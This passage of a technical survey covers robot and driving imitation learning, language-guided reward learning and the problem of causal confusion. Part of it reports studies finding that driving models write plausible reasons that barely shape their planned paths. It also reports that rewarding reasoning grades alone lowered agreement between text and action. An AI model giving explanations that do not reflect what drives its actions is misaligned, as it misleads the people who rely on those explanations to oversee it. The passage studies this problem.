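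The dataset has 700,000 video segments, and people check or write only about a tenth of the labels. Vision-language models such as GPT-5 write the rest after seeing the path the car took. These models, like AutoFocus-IL's object selection, can miss an unusual reason that only the driver knew. In NVIDIA's evaluation, the structured labels scored 132.8% higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5 also did the scoring, but its judgments matched people's 92% of the time.

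Training fits the reasoning r and the path a together, given the observation o. Written out for one example, the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi(r \mid o) - \log \pi(a \mid o, r)$$

The first part of the loss rewards writing the labelled sentence, and the second rewards predicting the path from the images and that sentence. In the sentence "Nudge left because of the stopped truck", for example, the words "nudge left" help to predict the path, particularly when the images are consistent with passing on either side. Given those words, "because of the stopped truck" adds little. The loss therefore trains the model to predict a path that follows the stated decision, but only weakly trains it to make the path depend on the stated cause.

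### Training with and without the reasons

NVIDIA tested the labels by fine-tuning three versions of the same base model on the same driving data. One learned only the path. Another also learned to write short descriptions of the car's motion, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and the third learned to write the full reasoning. Each model proposed six paths, and the table gives the average distance in metres between the closest one and the real path over six seconds.

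| Test | Path only | With motion descriptions | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| The same, in difficult scenes | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

Reasoning gave the lowest error in every row and helped most in difficult scenes, where the error fell by 13%. Motion descriptions, which contain no reasons, achieved about half of that reduction, and nearly three quarters for the larger model. Much of the benefit therefore comes from describing the manoeuvre before predicting the path, and a smaller part from explaining the reason for it.

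In simulation, the car left the road in 11% of 75 scenarios, down from 17%. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper reports as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scenario and the error ranges overlap. The driving was somewhat better, but the tests included no deliberately misleading cue, so they don't show whether the reasons reduced causal confusion.

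*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a less favourable result from an earlier comparison by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning. The models still planned well without the reasoning, and even without images, but planned worse without the text that described the driving context. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning was a by-product and did not cause the plan. NVIDIA's more carefully constructed labels may explain the difference, but the models and data also differ.

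*WorkDrive* (2026) extends chain-of-causation labels to roadwork. In robotics, *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) cites ThinkingVLA, which alternates between visual and written reasoning for manipulation. The paper also cites several models whose reasoning is latent, which means it stays in the network's internal numbers. Latent reasoning may help a robot act, but a person cannot read and correct it, and there is no obvious place to insert a demonstrator's reason.

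### When the reason is wrong about the person

Asking the demonstrator instead of an observer avoids some guesswork. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) presents 9.5 hours of driving in London during which drivers commented aloud on what was happening, so they did not have to reconstruct their reasons from a video. However, the vocabulary is only 34 words, which can express few unusual reasons.

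People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A policy trained on those explanations would learn to look for better stockings, even though the shoppers' choices depended on position. Driving involves many habits that people rarely put into words, so a driver who brakes from habit may be no better at explaining it than an observer.

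A mistaken explanation misleads the learner when the aim is to reproduce the person's behaviour. But for learning to do the task well, a person's account of what should matter may be more useful than an accurate report of what they habitually do. The driving studies mostly collect accounts of what should matter, since their annotators write as instructors, although the training loss still rewards copying what the driver did.

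### When the reason is right and the policy ignores it

A model can also write a sensible reason and act on something else. *Alpamayo-R1* gives an example from before the model's final stage of training. At a stop sign, the model wrote that the car should slow down, stop and then accelerate, but in the path it planned, the car stopped halfway and never moved off. The cloned car that never sets off at a green light fails in the same way, but here the model also gave a correct explanation.

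NVIDIA measured such mismatches by converting each path into simple motions and checking whether they fit the behaviour described in the text. It then continued training with reinforcement learning, using different rewards, including a grade from 0 to 5 that another model gave the written reasoning and a reward for agreement between the text and the path.

| Further training | Reasoning grade | Agreement of text and path | Path error (metres) |
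|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 |

Rewarding only the reasoning raised its grade but made it match the path less well. The grade came from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so the reasoning may have improved less than the grade suggests. Adding a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the path corrected the mismatch and lowered the path error. But the agreement check covers only the stated behaviour, not the reason given for it, so a model that outputs "slowing for the pedestrian" when it is slowing because of a brake light still gets full marks.

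To find out whether the text affects the path, researchers have to change one and watch the other. Manalu and colleagues did this with four driving models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the images the same, replaced the model's reasoning with an edited version and let the model plan again. Some edits reversed the decision or borrowed one from another scene, while others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless symbols. Since any change of wording can shift the path slightly, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

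$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{\text{paraphrase}}(s)$$

Here d_T(s) is how far the path moves in scene s after edit T. If reversing the decision moves the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres can be due to the change in meaning. Across models and benchmarks, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras.

Blanking the cameras removes nearly everything a driver needs, so one sentence could have a large effect and still matter less than that. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests the effect of the text more directly. For a single scene, it inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration. The planned paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the images or the car's recent motion. Removing the reasoning also left the paths of both tested models almost unchanged. The car's recent motion was enough to override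 the text, which is worrying because recent motion is also the cue behind the copycat problem.

Ignoring an inserted sentence is sometimes right. If the camera shows a pedestrian and the text has been changed to say that the road is clear, the car should brake. These tests also don't rule out a benefit from reasons during training. The agents in the "Tell me why" experiments had no explanations in the test, yet they still chose by the property they had learned to explain. But the edits do show that people cannot treat the text as a reliable account of why the car acted. This matters because people find explanations persuasive anyway. The review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an evaluation in which written explanations increased trust, and warns that decisions and explanations do not necessarily correlate. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026)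 treats this divergence as something to diagnose and steer in VLAs that reason.

Changing the scene is a better test for causal confusion than changing the text. Manalu and colleagues also took the object that a model had named as its reason, erased it from the images along with its shadows and reflections, and let the model reason and plan again. They prepared between 104 and 164 such cases for each of three models. If a car had said it was braking for a pedestrian, the possible results would mean the following:

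| Stated reason after the pedestrian is gone | Car's plan | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No longer mentions the pedestrian | Drives on | Both text and plan responded to the pedestrian |
| No longer mentions the pedestrian | Still brakes | The plan follows some other cue |
| Still mentions the pedestrian | Drives on | The plan responded to the pedestrian, but the text did not |
| Still mentions the pedestrian | Still brakes | Neither depended on seeing the pedestrian |

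We would expect causal confusion to produce the second result, although the other cue could be legitimate, such as a red light behind the pedestrian. Manalu and colleagues conclude from both kinds of test that the models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving.

Erasing an object still doesn't show which of its properties mattered. If the tidying robot stops reaching when the red cube disappears, it may have been responding to the colour or to the shape. Telling these apart would require showing it a blue cube and a red ball, much as Lampinen and colleagues gave each unusual property to a different object.

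## Masked IRL: turning an instruction into a list of relevant features

The driving models in the last section could generate a sensible reason and then plan a path that had little to do with it. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses language earlier, during training. A language model turns an instruction into a list of the inputs that matter for the task, and training then discourages the robot from relying on the others.

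### Why one path fits many rewards

Masked IRL is a form of reward learning, also called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the objective behind a demonstrator's actions rather than copying the actions, as behavioural cloning does. This objective is a reward function that gives every situation a score, and the robot looks for the path with the highest total. The objective can carry over to situations that the recordings don't cover. If the laptop moves to the other side of the table, a robot that has learned to keep away from laptops can plan a new path.

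The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that demonstrations alone cannot identify the right reward, because several rewards can have the same best behaviour. In Hwang and colleagues' example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table that has a laptop on it and a person beside it. The demonstrated path bends around the laptop and passes near the person. The demonstrator may have wanted to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or simply move in curves.

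Masked IRL uses a standard model of the demonstrator, who usually picks good paths but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of a path τ, given an instruction ℓ, is

$$p(\tau \mid \ell, \theta) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau \mid \ell)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R_\theta(\tau' \mid \ell)}}$$

where R is the total reward along the path, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward network, and the sum runs over the alternative paths. Training adjusts θ to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible.

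Two rewards can tie exactly under this formula. Suppose the laptop and the person are one metre apart and the mug moves along the line between them. When the mug is d metres from the laptop, a reward for distance from the laptop is d, and a reward for closeness to the person is −(1 − d), or d − 1. The two differ by 1 at every point, so for paths with the same number of steps the difference cancels out of the formula. More demonstrations with this layout would never separate the two rewards. To separate them, someone would have to think of recording demonstrations with the person standing somewhere else.

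### From a sentence to a mask

The robot's state is a list of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. Hwang and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o this list and an instruction, and had it mark each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. The result is a relevance mask, m. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and zeros for the other 13 numbers.

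The mask enters training through an extra loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{mask} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\ell,m}\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19}\left(1-m^{(j)}\right)\left|\,r_\theta(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r_\theta(s\mid\ell)\,\right|, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{IRL}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{mask}$$

Here r is the reward for a single state s, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. If that number is relevant, 1 − m is zero and the term disappears; otherwise, any change in the reward adds to the loss. EXPAND similarly penalised an agent working from images if its estimates changed when everything outside the trainer's marks was blurred.

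The loss resolves the ambiguity between the laptop and the person. Suppose the mug is 0.4 metres from the laptop and 0.6 metres from the person, and the random change moves the person's recorded position half a metre further away. Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation.

| Reward | Before | After | Change | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
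| Closeness to the person | −0.60 | −1.10 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Average of the two | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

All three rewards explain the demonstration equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. A constant reward would also avoid the penalty, but it would explain the demonstrations badly.

A mask specifies which features are relevant, but not how the reward should depend on them. "Stay close to the laptop" has the same mask as "stay away from the laptop", so the reward network has to learn the direction from the demonstrations and from the instruction itself, which it also receives. The gripper's position is relevant to almost every instruction about distance, so the mask allows a reward for keeping to the left half of the table, even if the demonstrator kept left only because the laptop was on the right. Ruling out that reward still requires demonstrations with the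 objects in different places.

### When the mask is wrong

A simpler approach is to delete the irrelevant inputs, as *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) did for cloned policies. The method, LGA, gives GPT-4 an instruction such as "something to drink water out of" and has it pick the relevant object types and colours. Software then blanks out the rest of the image, and the policy learns from what remains. In simulated tasks, these policies needed fewer demonstrations than policies cloned from full images and performed better with new colours and extra objects. The study's 18 participants also spent much less time correcting GPT-4's list than writing their own.

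Training cannot recover a relevant feature once it has been deleted from the input. Peng and colleagues point out that a policy fails if its input lacks something the task requires, whereas surplus features only slow learning. Masked IRL uses a penalty instead, which lets training correct some of these mistakes. If GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, training will still use the laptop's position if that explains the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty. With a very large λ, though, the penalty would have almost the same effect as deletion.

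Hwang and colleagues compared deletion with the penalty. Both did better than training without a mask when the masks were correct. With masks from GPT-4o, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty kept its advantage.

Masked IRL also measured how often the masks were wrong. Precision is the share of marked numbers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant numbers that are marked. The last two columns show roughly what these rates would mean for an instruction with six relevant numbers, such as the one about the laptop.

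| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Relevant numbers missed | Irrelevant numbers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0 of 6 | 1.6 of 13 |
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.5 of 6 | 4.8 of 13 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.7 of 6 | 2.2 of 13 |

If the mask includes an irrelevant number, the penalty doesn't apply to that number, so the reward can still depend on it, as in ordinary reward learning. Some of the mask's benefit is lost, but the result should be no worse than having no mask. Omitting a relevant number does more damage, because the loss then trains the reward to ignore something the person cares about. If the mask in the mug example included the person but not the laptop, the penalty would wrongly break the tie in favour of staying close to the person.

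With clear instructions, GPT-4o made only the less harmful kind of mistake, which is including irrelevant numbers. "Stay away" doesn't specify an object, so marking several is the cautious choice, which probably explains the low precision and high recall. Clarifying the instruction first removes more than half of the wrongly included numbers. The paper describes this as an improvement in every measure, but recall falls slightly, by about the measurement error. When the clarification names the wrong object, the mask may leave out the right one.

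### What the masks saved

In the simulated tests, a program replaced the people. Its preferences covered five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and how upright the mug was. A preference could favor more of each feature, favor less of it or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one that ignores all five. Hwang and colleagues trained one network on 40 of these preferences and then fine-tuned it on 30 new ones. They scored it by how often it ranked the better of two paths higher.

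Masked IRL did up to 15% better than LC-RL, a 2019 method for language-conditioned reward learning. LC-RL needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar score. The comparison used a version of LC-RL rebuilt with the same network as Masked IRL but without masks. This isolates the effect of the mask well, but it doesn't show how Masked IRL compares with a range of other methods.

For the real-robot test, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations, 24 for each of 50 preferences. Masked IRL again ranked the better of two paths higher more often than the comparison methods did. Hwang and colleagues also measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the path that the learned reward ranks highest. Masked IRL's regret was 44.8% lower than LC-RL's with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with correct masks, so mask errors removed about a quarter of the possible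 benefit. The choice was among recorded paths, so the test shows how well the reward ranks paths but not whether the robot can plan a good one by itself. The learned rewards also varied less when the researchers added noise to irrelevant numbers, but this is weaker evidence because the loss trains for exactly this.

These results depend on a state that someone had already divided into 19 named parts. That removed irrelevant cues before training began, whereas a camera image would also contain the wall, the tablecloth and the light. The white background that misled the bookshelf robot was a cue of this kind. The state also has no number for a notebook, so the instruction "don't pass over my notebook" would have nothing to mark as relevant. Extracting named parts from a camera image introduces other errors. When Peng and colleagues tried LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, most failures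 came from the software that labels objects in the image.

### Using the demonstration to complete the instruction

People often leave out of their instructions what seems obvious to them. To fill in what is missing, Masked IRL gives a second model, GPT-5, the instruction along with two paths, each as a list of states: the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then looks for a fuller instruction that explains why the demonstrator didn't take the shortest path.

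In the mug example, the path could be meant to avoid the laptop or to approach the person, while "stay away" could refer to the laptop, the person or the table. Only "stay away from the laptop" fits both the path and the instruction. If more than one reading fits, GPT-5 returns each as a separate training example, but it averaged only 1.12 readings per instruction.

Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation on six preferences, with instructions that left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The clarified versions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher than LC-RL with ambiguous ones.

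That comparison overstates the benefit of the clarifying step. Masked IRL ran the step five times and trained on the most accurate run, which can be identified only by someone who already knows the correct answers. The networks trained on clarified instructions also received clarified instructions in the test, while the others received only "stay away", and training can't teach a network which object that refers to. A program also wrote the ambiguous instructions, so it is unclear how well the method would handle instructions that people leave incomplete.

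A similar method for cloned policies, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), compares demonstrations with each other instead of with a shortest path. It looks for pairs that differ in ways the instruction doesn't explain. Suppose the task is to throw away a can, and the demonstrator steers Spot straight over a shirt but around a drill. GPT-4 can then suggest a hidden preference for avoiding electronics or, if it is uncertain, the system can ask the person. After such demonstrations, Spot also avoided a laptop, which wasn't in its training. In simulation, the method had the higher success rate overall, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four of nine tasks.

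### A confounded test for rewards

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026; a different Hwang) tested a case that none of these experiments covered, in which an irrelevant feature accompanies the right choice throughout training and the link is then reversed. The robot should handle the larger of two cubes, which in the picking task was always red during training and always blue in the test. The reward is learned from comparisons between two recorded paths, and each comparison comes with a stated reason, "the cube is larger".

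The method, ReCouPLe, needs no list of named features. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the network describes each path by another vector, φ. ReCouPLe splits the description into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Training makes the first part account for the preference. The stricter version also penalises any difference between the two paths in the reward that comes from the remainder. Colour should end up in this remainder. The table shows how often the stricter version and ordinary training chose the right path in the picking task after the colours changed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

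| Training | Numerical state | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| Two tasks, with reasons | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Four tasks, with reasons | 77.3% | 96.0% |

A score of 16.7% is far below chance, so the network was following the colour. Reasons corrected most of this, but adding the other tasks also helped, raising the image-based score to 53.3% without any reasons. In two of the four tasks, the larger cube was blue during training, which is itself evidence against relying on red. Reasons did not help in a pulling task with the numerical state, where the score was 90.7% without them and 86.0% with them.

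Only some of the comparisons need a reason. When a quarter of them had one, the score with the numerical state was still 78.3%. But a program supplied all the reasons, which were always correct, and all the tests were in simulation.

The demonstrations alone could not have shown which features were relevant. *TransMASK* (2026) learns a mask for a cloned policy without any language, and acknowledges that in small datasets the mask can include irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the actions. If the larger cube is always red, even more recordings of the same kind won't show whether size or color matters.

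### ALGAE: adding features until they explain the demonstration

Masked IRL starts with everything in the state and discounts what doesn't matter. ALGAE, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, starts with too few features and adds more:

1. The robot plans the best path under its current reward, which might include only the distance to the goal.
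2. GPT-4o compares this path with the demonstration and names one missing feature that would explain the difference, such as the distance to the laptop.
3. It writes code that calculates the feature from the state.
4. Reward learning finds a weight for each feature.
5. If the robot's new best path is close enough to the demonstration, the process stops. Otherwise, it repeats.

The next table shows results for a simulated arm carrying a cup to a goal that had moved since training. Each column covers a different hidden preference. A score of 1 means the best possible path, and 0 means the worst.

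| Method | Avoid laptop | Stay near table | Keep cup upright | Avoid person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o proposes features and weights without the demonstration | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o proposes all features at once, demonstrations set the weights | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Reward learned from all 97 numbers in the state | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
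| Random path | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

With so few demonstrations, a reward learned from the whole state did no better than choosing a path at random. GPT-4o's common sense helped even without a demonstration, but it tended to list many irrelevant features. ALGAE was clearly best at avoiding the laptop, but at avoiding the person it only matched the version that never used the demonstration.

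The stopping rule is unrealistic because the simulation used the true features, which the method is supposed to find, to decide whether two paths were close enough. In practice, a person would have to judge this by watching the robot. ALGAE also fails if GPT-4o never proposes the demonstrator's real reason, which may happen when the reason is unusual.

Nobody has compared ALGAE directly with Masked IRL, but the two are prone to different mistakes. ALGAE can add a feature it initially missed, because the missing feature leaves part of the demonstration unexplained and the loop continues. It has no step for removing a feature it added by mistake.

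### From laptops to electronics

A demonstration with a laptop also leaves open whether the person wants the robot to avoid laptops or to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the broader intent by comparing demonstrations with other paths, such as the shortest one. When a new object appears, the model decides whether it plays the same role as an object from training. If so, the robot applies the reward it learned for the old object. Otherwise, it ignores the new one.

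On four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT picked the better of two paths more often than methods that matched objects by appearance or by name. It beat the next best method by about 7% in two tasks and 20% in the other two. But the intent behind a demonstration can also be ambiguous. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be packing art supplies, which include modelling clay, or painting supplies, which don't. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's choice between broad and narrow intents can be unpredictable.

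*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) combines all three kinds of edit in a method called FLEX. Suppose a kitchen robot's reward uses the distances to its goal and to the fridge, and a person tells it not to burn itself on the stove. FLEX should add a feature for distance to the stove, broaden it to all heat sources so that it covers the kettle, and drop the fridge feature.

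In seven simulated scenarios that needed different edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same scale as ALGAE's results. ALGAE scored 1.00 when it only had to add a feature, but 0.59 when it also had to remove one. A method that listed every feature and then deleted the irrelevant ones scored 1.00 when removal was enough, but 0.70 when a feature needed generalising. In separate trials, GPT-4o made the wrong edit in 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of removals.

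Twelve people also typed corrections in their own words, a test the Masked IRL experiments did not include. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for how well it did the task and understood what they meant. However, the researchers told them which preference to convey and showed them the path the robot should take, so the study tested natural wording but not personal preferences.

FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter. It ignores information about how much they matter, such as the "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop." It also relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. In its coffee-carrying task, a wooden bowl on the table is only a distraction. Someone who wanted to protect that bowl, perhaps because it was a gift, would have to say so, and FLEX might then broaden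 the request to every dish on the table.

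## Asking people which features matter

A learner that asks questions relies less on people remembering to mention what matters, such as a wooden bowl they want to protect. It can ask for an action ("What would you do here?"), a comparison ("Which of these two paths is better?") or a judgement about a feature ("Does distance from the bowl matter?").

### How much one answer can tell

Suppose exactly one of eight candidate features matters, and the learner considers each equally likely. One bit of information halves the possibilities, so finding the right feature takes three bits.

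Each candidate feature corresponds to a rule, such as "brake when the light is on". If the only choices are to brake or not, asking for an action is most useful where four of the eight rules require braking, because the answer then gives one bit of information. The answer gives no information where all eight rules require braking. Similarly, asking someone to compare two paths gives one bit if path A is better by four of the features and path B is better by the other four, but nothing if path A is better by all eight.

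When the learner asks whether one particular feature matters, the answer is "yes" with probability 1/8, so on average it gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2\tfrac{1}{8}-\tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{7}{8}\approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

The usual answer is "no", which rules out only one feature.

| First question | At best | At worst | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you do here? (two possible actions) | 1 bit | 0 | 3 if well chosen |
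| Which of these two is better? | 1 bit | 0 | 3 if well chosen |
| Does this feature matter? | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits | 4.4 on average, 7 at most |
| Which feature matters? | 3 bits | 3 bits | 1 |

Asking about one feature at a time looks inefficient here because only one feature matters. If any combination of features could matter, as in the *Pong* case, each yes-or-no answer would give a full bit of information.

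Asking people which features matter also works without a situation in which the rules lead to different actions. Such situations are rare in confounded recordings and can be dangerous to set up on a real road. However, knowing that a feature matters doesn't tell us whether more of it is better or worse. Four well-chosen comparisons would show both which feature matters and whether more of it is better or worse.

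### One policy for every set of causes

De Haan and colleagues rely on questions about actions. Their procedure first trains a single network to act on any subset of the features:

1. For each training example, the software draws a random mask G, with a one or a zero for each feature, and hides the features marked zero. The network receives what is left, along with G itself, and learns to predict the expert's action. It then contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ masks.
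2. A mixture of these policies runs the task. The software picks the observations on which the policies disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.
3. It scores a sample of masks by how well their policies predict the expert's answers.
4. It fits one weight per feature to these scores and returns the mask that the weights favour.

Alternatively, the learner can try out the policies. Each trial runs one mask's policy for a whole episode, and the total reward replaces the score from step 3.

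Fitting weights keeps the search manageable, since 30 features need 30 weights instead of a billion scores. It also assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, which can make the scores misleading if two features are useful only together.

De Haan and colleagues also checked whether they could identify the causes from the recordings alone. In MountainCar, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the confounded version adds the previous action to the car's position and speed. They measured how much information each input adds about the next action once the previous observation and action are known. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the misleading cue added 0.027. Position and speed add little because they follow almost entirely from the previous step, so the test can't identify them as the causes.

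The procedure found the right features in MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using either expert questions or trial runs. Trial runs brought the score close to that of an unconfounded policy after tens of episodes. Expert questions improved the score within a few queries, although in Hopper they closed only part of the gap to the unconfounded policy. DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. DAgger learns the behaviour itself from the expert's answers, whereas this procedure uses them only to choose among existing policies.

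Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, but trial runs did. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect predictor of the score. But trial runs need a score, which imitation learning is supposed to do without, and a driving policy would have to make its mistakes on the road. The experts were trained networks, so these results don't show how well people would answer.

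The procedure also needs each number to stand for one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three numbers together, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165, and the score after 30 trial episodes fell from −137 to −145.

### What people ask, and what they can answer

People learning a task mostly ask about features. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 12 people learn four tabletop tasks from two recorded demonstrations each. Participants asked about 41 questions each, of which 82% were about features, 14% were about whether an action was right, and 4% were requests for a demonstration. Only 28% of the feature questions asked whether something mattered at all. Most of the rest asked whether a feature had to have, or could have, a particular value, such as whether the top circle must be green. The experiment encouraged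 this pattern somewhat, because participants could replay the demonstrations and could not ask what the task was for.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot three kitchen skills, and the robot asked two scripted questions about each.

| What the robot asked for | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on its own attempt at pouring cereal | 3 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 3.3 s |
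| A demonstration of adding salt from a new position | 2 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 24.1 s |
| Whether a feature of pouring soda mattered | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 7.2 s |

Several people misunderstood the feature questions. Excluding those people, the average answer took 4.1 seconds. The differences in ease were not statistically significant, and each kind of question was asked about only one skill, so they may exist because pouring soda is easier to talk about than adding salt. One participant could not answer yes or no about pouring from different heights because the answer depended on the circumstances. The robot did not learn from the answers, so the study measured how people felt about the questions but not how much the answers would help the robot learn.

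*Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, 2018) compared ways of asking people which features a robot should use to sort groceries into four classes. The 30 participants saw the real objects. Ten ticked the useful features on a list of 84, another ten crossed out the useless ones, and the remaining ten picked example objects. A classifier using the ticked features was significantly more accurate than one using features chosen by an algorithm when both had 12 training examples, but the two were about equal with 100. Ticking useful features also worked better than crossing out useless ones.

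The significance tests count ten people's choices, each tried on ten training sets, as 100 separate results, which treats the results as more independent than they were. The feature list may also have made the task easy. By my count of the published categories, 48 of the 84 features describe the robot's own position, arms and hands, which are irrelevant to whether an object is a drink or a vegetable.

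*An HRI Approach to Feature Selection* (Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz, 2016) supports that suspicion. Online participants chose from 16 features, all describing the object. The features they chose worked about as well as an algorithm's choices for sorting groceries, but for emptying a dishwasher they worked worse on average than the full set. When asked what else would help, participants suggested features that were not on the list, such as a handle or the material.

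People also need to understand what the features mean. In a follow-up to the 2018 study, 48 people chose features for three other tasks. Their choices largely matched those made in earlier research for playing *Pac-Man* and steering a robot through a crowd, but not for telling fire from smoke in thermal images, where the options included the skewness of the pixel intensities.

### Adding "why" to a comparison

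A comparison gives at most one bit, and a follow-up question can add to it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive and asked which they preferred, then which of seven features was most responsible. Their model of the second answer is

$$P(f \mid \theta)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta_i\,|\Delta_i|}}$$

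where θ_f is the importance of feature f, Δ_f is how much the two drives differ in it, and β is how reliably the person answers. The answer is therefore about this particular pair. Someone who cares most about distance from other cars may still name speed if both drives keep the same distance.

Ten experienced drivers answered 20 queries with the follow-up question and 20 without. Each then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations, and they chose the one learned with the follow-up question 74% of the time. This is stronger evidence than most in this area because the participants judged by their own preferences, not by a rule the researchers gave them. But each query with a follow-up contains two questions, so that method learned from up to twice as many answers.

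Asking the feature question may also make people's comparisons more reliable. In a pilot study, the estimated reliability of their comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For two drives whose true rewards differ by 0.5, that would raise the chance of picking the better one from 69% to 94%. Basu and colleagues note that when their software was going to ask about features, it chose pairs that differed in only a few of them, which could also explain the improvement.

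In simulation, allowing "I don't know" answers improved learning only when the software chose its queries without accounting for them. When it did account for them, it learned about as badly as with comparisons alone.

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assigned 36 people to three versions of a mushroom-picking task with six features. Those who had to give a preference on every feature found the task harder and took longer than those who only compared mushrooms. Those who compared mushrooms and also described the important features in words did not find it harder or take longer than the comparison-only group.

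Peng and colleagues treat any feature that a person leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. If someone prefers mushroom A because of its colour, swapping the two mushrooms' weights should not change the preference. If the two options differ in five unmentioned features, one answer yields 31 further training comparisons. The added comparisons helped most when few features mattered. But people also leave out what seems obvious, which is the problem Masked IRL is meant to solve. With Peng and colleagues' method, every such omission would produce wrong training data.

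### Teaching a feature the robot lacks

All of these questions assume that the right feature is already on the list. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let a person add one. Suppose a robot knows about the table and the cup's angle but not about laptops, and someone pushes its arm away from a laptop:

1. The robot estimates how well its current features explain the push. If the fit is poor, it concludes that a feature is missing.
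2. It asks for feature traces. In each trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak.
3. A network learns a number φ(s) for every state s that should fall steadily along each trace.
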